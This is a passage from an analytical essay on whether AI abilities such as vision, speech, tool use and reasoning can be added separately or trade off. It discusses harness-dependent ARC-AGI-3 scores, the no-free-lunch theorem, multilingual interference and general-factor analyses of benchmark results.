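GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, read and wrote only text. Within five years language models could also use tools, interpret images, hold spoken conversations and reason at length. Khoja and Hiscott name images, audio, mathematics and a much larger context window as the main improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5. These later additions are a natural test of whether the abilities must be built together, since developers would then have had to start again each time.

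Developers have mostly been able to add abilities one at a time. In 2021 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into WebGPT, which could search the web, by training the existing model further on demonstrations and human judgements. DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, could answer questions about pictures. Its developers kept the weights of an existing language model fixed and trained new layers that fed visual information into it. Developers have also added long reasoning through post-training, as with R1-Zero.

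Adding speech to a language model as a separate part was enough for a usable conversation, but training one model on text and audio together made the conversation much more natural. When ChatGPT first got a voice in 2023, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another model read it aloud. The language model needed no training on audio. But the transcript lost tone of voice and background noise, and with GPT-4 the reply took 5.4 seconds on average. In 2024 OpenAI trained a single model, GPT-4o, on text, images and audio together, which cut the average to about a third of a second. GPT-4o could also laugh and sing.

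Google trained its first Gemini models on several media together in 2023, so developers do see advantages in integration, but that doesn't make it necessary. The history does show that some abilities have prerequisites. In 2022, Google researchers found that asking a model to write out its reasoning helped very large models but did little for small ones. Prerequisites are a reason to build abilities in a certain order, whereas the claim that abilities must be built together means that no order will work.

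The strong version of the claim therefore looks wrong for images, speech, tools and long reasoning. It is still most plausible for lasting learning. A system that learns by changing its weights changes something all its other abilities use, so developers may be unable to add this ability without affecting the others. With earlier additions, developers avoided this problem by either keeping the old weights fixed or doing all the training before release.

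### Adding an ability from outside the model

Developers can also add an ability without changing a model's weights, through a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, and it manages the model's context.

To give a model a calculator, the harness puts a description of the tool into the model's context. When the model needs a calculation, it writes a request in an agreed format. The harness runs the calculation and adds the answer to the context, and the model carries on writing. The model doesn't have to learn long multiplication, but it does have to recognise when a calculation is needed and state it correctly.

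A harness can improve reasoning too. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24, for example (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of these puzzles when it wrote out one chain of reasoning. It solved 74% with Tree of Thoughts, a harness that has the model propose several partial solutions, judge which are promising and abandon the others. Qureshi and colleagues cite this 2023 result but regard such methods as transitional because they don't give the model memory, self-awareness or physical grounding.

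External memory is a store of notes or documents outside the model. The harness searches it and copies the relevant passages into the context. *Continual Learning*, an essay on memory in AI, raises the same doubts about such workarounds as Hendrycks and colleagues, and gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. The example is poorly chosen, since a written log would solve that problem. A log would help much less if the robot kept overwatering the ferns because it couldn't judge how damp the soil was. People get better at judging this through practice, and much of what they learn is hard to write down.

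Groups of agents provide a third way to extend a model. One copy can write a program while another looks for mistakes, each with its own instructions and a fresh context. But to coordinate, the agents must write and read messages, and anything an agent leaves out is unavailable to the others. Ten agents that all communicate with each other form 45 pairs to keep in agreement, and a hundred form 4,950. A coordinator cuts the number of links to one per helper, but then everything has to pass through the coordinator's context. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

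Whether dividing work among agents helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. This is some support for the integration view, because reasoning that depends on earlier steps seems to get much worse when it's divided among agents. However, the models were from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

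### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is the clearest recent case of software changing what a model can do. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a score of 70% does not mean the system finished 70% of the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced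 the deletions with summaries, a method called compaction. Without any retraining, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, responded that its official scores used a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September the organisation was publishing results for two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard one as a minimal interface in which the model decides which notes to carry forward. The other uses a "provider adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long histories as the model's maker intended.

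| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini and the standard score for Fable. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the set-up but whose figures for the other three models match their adapted scores. The leading model changes with the set-up, as Fable is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up but slightly behind it on the adapted one.

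More reasoning did not make up for the lost memory. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the no-reasoning setting. At the maximum reasoning setting, the adapted run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run, and the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

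The adapter contains no strategy for the games. It gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, so it did not supply the missing ability on its own. OpenAI also says that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning. The memory is outside the weights, but the model learned to use it during training, so the adapter was not quite an unplanned addition. The result is good evidence that abilities can be stored in different places, but weaker evidence that developers can create them independently.

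The standard score is also informative, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A person with a poor memory can accomplish a lot with careful notes. Knowing what to write down is itself an ability, and on this evidence GPT-6.2 Astra has less of it than Fable 5.2.

### Testing the model or the system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They expect testing the core model alone to become increasingly impractical, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the components may be hard to separate. Such a test would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use. Nobody proposes removing a person's memory to test her reasoning, even though the brain also has many specialised but connected systems.

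Adding abilities through external tools has drawbacks, as its proponents admit. A model's apparent intelligence depends on its harness, the software that connects it to tools, as though a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory for history.

Their minimum safeguard is to give human participants the same tools as the AI. This matters for ARC-AGI-3, where one further set-up, called PRO-LONG, let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize's human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined. The participants could, however, remember what they had just been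 thinking. The adapted set-up is therefore probably the fairest of the three for comparing models with people, although the standard one is better for comparing models with each other.

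## What would make a trade-off between abilities unavoidable?

Even if developers can add abilities to a system one at a time, each new ability might weaken the old ones. Whether this is unavoidable depends on the cause. Some trade-offs shrink with more computing power, others disappear with a better training method, and a few would remain even with both.

### Performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility

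Researchers in many fields have studied trade-offs in animals and machines, mostly without reading each other. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, bring this work together by describing four properties of any system that has a goal:

- performance, or how well the system produces the intended result
- efficiency, or how little time, energy, memory or machinery it uses
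- robustness, or how well it keeps performing despite noise, damage and other disturbances
- flexibility, or how wide a range of inputs it can handle, including new ones

The best-known conflict between efficiency and performance is between speed and accuracy. Someone trying to recognise a friend across a foggy street gets a noisy impression from each glance, so taking more glances makes her judgement more accurate but slower. If the errors in these impressions are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of glances, so halving the error takes four times as long.

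Generalists trade some performance and efficiency for more flexibility than specialists have. Insects that feed on only a few plants often choose food faster and with fewer mistakes than insects that feed on many, though the evidence is mixed. London taxi drivers, who memorise the layout of the city, did worse than bus drivers at learning new spatial information.

Giving up some of one property can ease a conflict between two others. Averaging the predictions of many statistical models, for example, can improve both accuracy and resistance to noise, but it takes more computation. A system can also have separate parts with different strengths, so that it doesn't depend on a single compromise. Mammals have both a fast, inaccurate circuit and a slow, accurate one for reacting to predators.

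Del Giudice and Crespi apply their framework to single systems with a fairly well-defined function, and they acknowledge that it does not directly cover competition between systems with different functions. The framework gives good reasons to expect that hurrying a reasoner will make it less accurate, but by itself it gives no reason to expect that a better reasoner will have worse vision.

### The Pareto frontier

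Suppose a developer could build any of four models for the same money:

| Design | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 60 |

D is a poor choice because B is better at both mathematics and vision. No design is better than A, B or C at both, so those three form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no ability can improve without loss to another. A developer has to choose between the abilities only on the frontier, so one who has built D can still improve both together.

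A larger budget or a new method can move the frontier outward. A system may also be well short of it. For example, OpenAI improved both GPT-5.6 Sol's performance and its efficiency on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

Nobody knows where the frontier is, because it includes designs nobody has tried. If a model's vision gets worse after training in mathematics, the loss may have been unavoidable, or the developer may have trained the model badly.

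### Where trade-offs come from

Two abilities trade off when they draw on the same fixed budget. If a training run can process 10 trillion tokens, every token of code takes the place of a token of something else, such as French. More compute eases this conflict, although the developer still has to divide the larger budget. The loss may also be small, since a model that has already learned most of what it can from French text loses little if its developer replaces some of that text with code.

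Interference occurs when two tasks need different values of the same parameters. For example, a model with one parameter, w, might have an error of (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another. Setting w to 1 gives no error on the first task but an error of 4 on the second. The best compromise is w = 0, which gives an error of 1 on each. With a second parameter, the model could use a different value for each task and have no error on either. A larger model can therefore reduce interference, and so can a method that reserves some parameters for each task. If the two tasks needed nearly the same value of w, sharing it would help, because training on either task would improve both.

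A training target can also reward one ability and ignore another. If a developer rewards a coding model only for programs that pass their tests, nothing in that training keeps the programs readable. More compute doesn't solve this and may make it worse, because it trains the model further toward the wrong target. Rewarding readability as well could solve it, if someone can measure readability.

The last source of unavoidable trade-offs is a mathematical limit. Del Giudice and Crespi give the example of a thermostat that measures and corrects changes in a room's temperature. Making it better at cancelling slow changes, such as the room cooling at night, makes it amplify fast ones, such as those from another heater that switches on and off every few minutes. The gain and the loss are exactly equal, and a faster processor would not help. However, the limit holds only under the theorem's assumptions,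 and a thermostat programmed with the other heater's timetable could adjust in advance. Some researchers have proved a similar limit for accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning in AI, under strict definitions of all three.

| Source of the trade-off | Does more compute remove it? | Does a better method remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | It relaxes the conflict, but the new budget is also finite | Partly, by getting more from the same budget |
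| Interference in shared parameters | Often, if it pays for a larger model | Often, by separating the tasks or balancing the training |
| Training target that rewards one ability | No | Yes, if developers can measure and reward the other ability |
| Mathematical limit | No | Only by changing the problem or its assumptions |

Researchers can distinguish these sources by changing one thing at a time. If a conflict disappears in a larger model trained on the same data, the smaller model probably lacked capacity. If it disappears when the reward changes, the original reward caused it.

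### How unequal budgets hide a trade-off

Looking at whether two abilities rise together is a much less reliable test. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how traits that compete for the same resource can still rise together across a population. Their reasoning also applies to three imaginary AI systems that each divide a budget between two abilities:

| System | Budget | Ability A | Ability B |
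|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

Within each system, each unit spent on A leaves one less for B. Yet across the three systems, the correlation between the two abilities is about 0.94, because the systems with more to spend are better at both. If all three had a budget of 20 and divided it in the same proportions, their scores on A and B would be 12 and 8, 9 and 11, and 11 and 9, and the correlation would be −1.

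Which pattern appears depends on whether systems differ more in their budgets or in their priorities. Let R be a system's budget and p the share it spends on A, so that A = pR and B = (1 − p)R. If R and p vary independently across systems, then

covariance of A and B = m(1 − m) × variance of R − variance of p × mean of R²

where m is the average share. A positive covariance means that the abilities tend to rise together. Differences in budget increase the first term, and differences in priorities increase the second. In the example the first term is about 39 and the second is about 3, so the budgets hide the trade-off almost completely.

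AI companies' budgets differ enormously, and a larger budget can improve several abilities at once, so a positive correlation among benchmark scores can't rule out a trade-off. It can't establish one either, since the scores would also rise together if the abilities helped each other. To test for a trade-off, researchers need to compare systems with equal resources, or change how one system divides its resources and measure the effect on each ability. Del Giudice and Crespi point out that extra resources may also reduce how much of one ability a system loses for each gain in the other.

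### The argument that AI must specialise

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue broadly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality has serious drawbacks. Their co-authors include LeCun, whose plan for an integrated system came up earlier. They consider even human intelligence specialised, and use Magnus Carlsen as an example. He may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is weak compared with a good chess program, and people call him brilliant only because other people are worse.

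They propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, and would not expect it to have every skill from the start.

Three of their arguments bear on trade-offs. The first is the no-free-lunch theorem, which they take to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The second is that energy is finite, so a system that spreads its energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none left for each. The third is negative transfer, in which training on one task harms another because the tasks compete for capacity or push the parameters in conflicting directions. They conclude that a system that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry is unlikely to match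 a specialist at either. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

The energy argument works against a system that must do literally everything, but most definitions of AGI are limited to what people can do, and many human tasks overlap. Suppose ten tasks each require 90 units of common knowledge, such as language and logic, and 10 units of their own. Ten specialists would have to learn 1,000 units in total, whereas a single system that learned the common part once would have to learn 190. Specialists are more efficient only if the tasks have little in common or if combining them causes a lot of interference.

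Negative transfer happens, but developers can reduce it. One way is to build a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation works better. They may be right, but the result is still one system that can do many things, which is all that most definitions of AGI require. The design therefore supports specialising the parts of a model but is only weak evidence for specialised products. The success of the general-purpose model Fable 5.2 in both physics and programming is some evidence against specialised products.

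### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The best-known version of the theorem comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns searching for the best option in a finite set X. A problem is a function f that gives each option a cost from a finite set Y. An algorithm tries one new option at a time, and can use the costs it has already seen to choose the next. After m different options it has produced a sequence of m costs, written here as d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and for any d,

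Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P is the probability that an algorithm produces the sequence d on the problem f. Each sum covers every possible function from X to Y with equal weight. Any performance measure based on d therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including one that picks options at random. In a later paper, Wolpert and Macready summarise the result as "any two algorithms are equivalent when their performance is averaged across all possible problems".

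For example, if each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever two boxes a player opens first, she finds at least one coin in six of the eight. No strategy for choosing the second box improves her chances, because the contents of the first give no information about the others. But if the third box always contains a coin, only four arrangements remain. A player who starts with the third box then always finds a coin on her first try, while one who starts with the first box does so in only two of the four.

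The theorem therefore does not favour specialists over generalists, because a specialist's average performance over all possible problems is also no better than that of random search. AlphaFold succeeds because proteins have regularities that its design and training exploit, and a general system could also succeed if the problems it faced had regularities in common. The theorem's only measure of effort is the number of different options tried, so a trade-off based on energy or computing time would need a separate argument.

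Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and not a claim about the real world. Expected performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems it is likely to face:

expected performance = Σ P(f) × performance on f

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. This formula allows a general system to do well, provided that it performs well on the problems with high probability.

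Wolpert cautions that merely knowing some problems are more likely than others is not enough to justify a particular algorithm, because every algorithm again performs equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. This applies even to the common scientific practice of testing several methods on unseen data and choosing the one that does best. Without some assumption about the world, researchers have no formal reason to prefer this to choosing the one that does worst.

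Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take this. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes the dispute and quotes Schurz, who objects that anyone who gives all possibilities equal weight has assumed from the start that the world is irregular and that learning can't work. Wolpert's side can reply that any other weighting also needs a justification. This is David Hume's problem of why the past should be a guide to the future, and it applies to a protein specialist as much as to an AGI.

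### Whether real problems have enough in common

Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* which narrower sets of problems the theorem still covers. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average only when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, two delivery routes that differ by one turn usually have similar lengths, but shuffling the lengths among all the routes would destroy that pattern.

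In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that real problems from very different fields share a structure that one learner can exploit. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them. Almost all possible data have no such program. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data sets are usually much more compressible than that, so by weighting all possible problems equally, the theorem gives almost all the weight to problems unlike any that people face.

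They also tested whether a learner designed for one field has a preference for simplicity that helps in others. They rearranged tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images, then gave these to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new examples. In another experiment, GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to number sequences that simple rules could generate, and language models with random, untrained parameters showed a similar tendency.

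This is a good answer to the claim that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general learners, but a weaker one to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that a specialist will be better at its own task. A vision network that can learn something about airline delays may still do worse than a method designed for tables. Experiments are needed to show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Goldfeder and colleagues report a different reply, which Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk made in December 2025. The two men argued that people who hold this position confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. General intelligence, as they define it, is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They think the human brain is extremely general in this sense.

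Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides could be right, because people may be unable to learn most conceivable tasks and still have all the generality that an AGI needs under the usual definitions, which compare it only with people. Goldfeder and colleagues reject those definitions because a standard limited to human abilities isn't truly general, but this objection is to the name and doesn't show that a system meeting the standard is impossible. Their own goal also requires a learner that can adapt to any human task. If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out general learners, it would rule out theirs too. They avoid this by counting only useful tasks.

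### Learning quickly or doing two things at once

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues have found a trade-off that arises when a neural network uses the same representation for several tasks. A representation is the pattern of activity that the network uses to encode an input, such as an image. Training on one of these tasks can help the network learn the others, but the tasks may interfere with each other if the network performs them at the same time.

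Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, showed this with a simulated drone flying over an ocean. The drone's network received map coordinates and a camera image, and could report either a position in the image or a type of object, such as a whale or a boat. Pairing each input with each output gave four tasks.

Suppose the network has to turn the coordinates into a position and, at the same time, the image into a type of object. If each input has one representation that both tasks share, the coordinates also affect the object output and the image also affects the position output. Each output then receives two signals and may be wrong. Separate representations for each task keep the signals apart, but the network has to learn more representations and can't reuse what it learned for another task.

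The team varied how many of the network's internal units the tasks shared. More sharing made learning faster but caused more errors when the network did two tasks at once. Some errors remained even with no deliberate sharing. In a second experiment, the more the network practised doing two tasks together, the more separate its representations became and the more slowly it learned.

The same trade-off may explain why people can walk while talking but can't do two sums in their heads at once. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) suggests that brains have this limit because shared representations help them learn quickly and apply what they learn to new situations. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) argues that the best balance depends on the tasks and the environment. Sharing is more useful when doing tasks one after another adds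 little time.

However, the tasks in these experiments conflict only when the network performs them in the same pass. A network with shared representations can still do all four well one at a time, so the results don't imply that learning to see makes a system worse at reasoning. Ravi and colleagues note that several copies of a trained network could each do a different task. This avoids the interference but takes more memory and computation, so the trade-off becomes a loss of efficiency. Fable 5.2 used this kind of solution when it built its operating system.

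### The curse of multilinguality

Languages are a convenient way to measure interference during training, because researchers can add them in controlled amounts and test each one separately. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook AI trained language models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. At first, adding languages helped those with little text, because the model could apply what it had learned from similar languages. Performance then fell as the team added more, an effect they called the curse of multilinguality. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 71.8% for the model with 7 languages and 67.7% for the one with 100.

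The drop had two causes, because the languages competed for both the model's parameters and its training time. To see how much of the drop depended on the model's size, the team tried larger models with more languages. A larger model removed the loss for 30 languages, matching the original model's performance with 7, but an even larger model with 100 languages still fell short.

*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang et al., 2023) compared more than 10,000 models covering over 250 languages. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the same language. But it made the models worse at languages that already had plenty of text. The models were tiny even for 2023, so they probably ran out of capacity much sooner than a commercial model would.

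Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 training experiments for *ATLAS* (2025), with models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. They estimate that a developer can double the number of languages without loss of performance by using 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much training data. Each language then gets about 17% less data than before, but learning from the other languages makes up for it. Norwegian benefits most from Swedish and German, for example, and Malay from Indonesian.

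Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling the languages takes about 1.18 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96 times as much compute. Training two separate models, each with half the languages, would take almost the same amount. The combined model would need much less storage, though, because it has only 18% more parameters than one of the separate models, while the pair has twice as many.

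In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality when they trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on between 25 and 400 languages. Adding other languages did not necessarily make the models worse at English, provided that each language had enough text. The early losses seem to have come mainly from too little capacity and data rather than from a basic conflict between languages. Languages are a favourable case, though, because they describe the same world and often have similar grammar. Two abilities with less in common, such as writing essays and controlling a robot's fingers, might gain less from sharing parameters and need more capacity of their own.

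## Do abilities rise together from one model to the next?

Controlled experiments like those on languages are expensive, so most of the evidence about other abilities comes from the published scores of finished models. These scores nearly always rise together. A model that scores higher than others in mathematics usually does so in coding and science too. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods for studying it. The pattern is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks, mainly because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

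### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that this was due to a single general ability, which he called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the long debate that followed and applies the psychologists' methods to language models.

The methods start from a table of correlations, one for each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, 0 means that they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means that one falls steadily as the other rises. Principal component analysis summarises the table. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among the test-takers, which is the first component. The second component captures as much as it can of what is left, and so on. If every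 pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, and there are K tests, then

first component's share of the variance = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The first component of ten tests with correlations of 0.72 would therefore account for about 75% of the variance, compared with 10% if the tests were uncorrelated. In people, it usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method. Researchers use it to explain the variation that the tests share, setting aside whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions. When one factor explains most of the shared variation, they call it a general factor.

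A general factor describes the scores without explaining them, and psychologists have proposed several explanations that don't involve a single general ability. In process overlap theory, each test draws on several mental processes, and some of these, such as controlling attention, help with many tests. In mutualism, abilities begin separately but help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Both theories predict that scores will rise together, but neither includes a single underlying quantity that a teacher or AI developer could increase to improve every ability.

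### The general factor in language models

Ryan Burnell, later the first author of Google DeepMind's list of ten abilities, published the first factor analysis of language models with three co-authors in 2023. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But Burnell's team had a tiny sample, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

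David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to sort the tests into categories from the theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the data didn't support this. A general factor plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge fitted better. They suggested that the general factor might reflect achievement more than intelligence, since a model can do well on a test because it has learned the material.

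Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks and found that all ten depended heavily on a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 and again found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

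| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of all the variation in the scores and others are shares of only the variation that the tests have in common. Zhu's 96 entries also include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

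A single number per model captures most, but not all, of the differences in ability between models. Zhu predicted each model's scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from its scores on the others. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so the differences that the average misses are probably real but small.

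### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly level, relies on the general factor. It combines 39 benchmarks, and it belongs to a family of methods that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. In the simplest version,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises above that as ability increases. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them through shared tests. It requires assuming that each model has only one ability. This assumption works fairly well. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, although the lowest is 0.46.

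Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture. The first component of the raw scores captures about half the variation, and its main weights are all positive and similar in size. The second component is barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

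Epoch attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, though it could also be a trade-off between abilities. If Epoch is right, the component reflects what the company chose to work on and doesn't show that training a model to operate a computer makes it worse at interpreting a video.

Epoch describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers can afford to improve them all. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that explanation, though the data might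 improve other abilities too.

Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. But abilities have little to trade off in the deep world, while in the contingent world every improvement uses money and computation that could have gone to something else, even when all the scores are rising.

In August 2026, other researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities per model: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. They wanted to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so a single number can't represent both patterns. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-ability version did.

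However, only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions the calculation gave different abilities each time it ran. The researchers therefore assumed that each new model in a family was probably better than the one before. Their formula also doesn't allow any ability to lower a score. Both choices are reasonable for tracking progress, but they partly rule out trade-offs in advance, so the four-ability index is a poor tool for detecting them.

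### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped the models into four periods. For those with complete results, he analysed four benchmarks: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
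|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that in 2023 every company was training larger models on more data, so all the abilities improved together. Then their approaches diverged. Some models began to use long chains of reasoning, which helped with competition mathematics and graduate-level science more than with recalling facts. Models then seemed to differ along a second dimension, with those that search deeply for an answer at one end and those that recall many facts at the other.

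The fall to 64% is the paper's most striking result, but also its least well supported. It rests on four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm a second factor. He could not apply the usual check, which compares the components with those from random data of the same size, to so small a group. By a rough calculation, unrelated scores from four models on four benchmarks would still produce a first component of about 60% on average, because scores from so few models tend to correlate by chance. The 64% is therefore compatible with a general factor that had broken up completely, one that had hardly changed, or anything in between.

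The earlier decline has better support. When Krakauer added a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. He attributes this to real differences between the companies' methods, since models released within a few months of each other have little time trend to distort the result. But the first component also shrinks when models become more alike in overall quality, even if the relationship between their abilities stays the same. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the better models less room to stand out. Each period has only seven models, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

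Krakauer also claims that some abilities trade off against each other. He subtracts the first component from every score and calculates the correlations between the remainders. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that "Knowledge trades off against code" once the general factor is removed.

The subtraction produces negative correlations by itself, which is easiest to see with two exams. A student with 80 in maths and 70 in French has an average of 75, so the remainders are +5 and −5. Another with 50 and 60 has remainders of −5 and +5. Every student's remainders are mirror images, so their correlation is −1, even if learning maths makes people better at French. With K tests that contribute about equally to the first component and have remainders of similar size,

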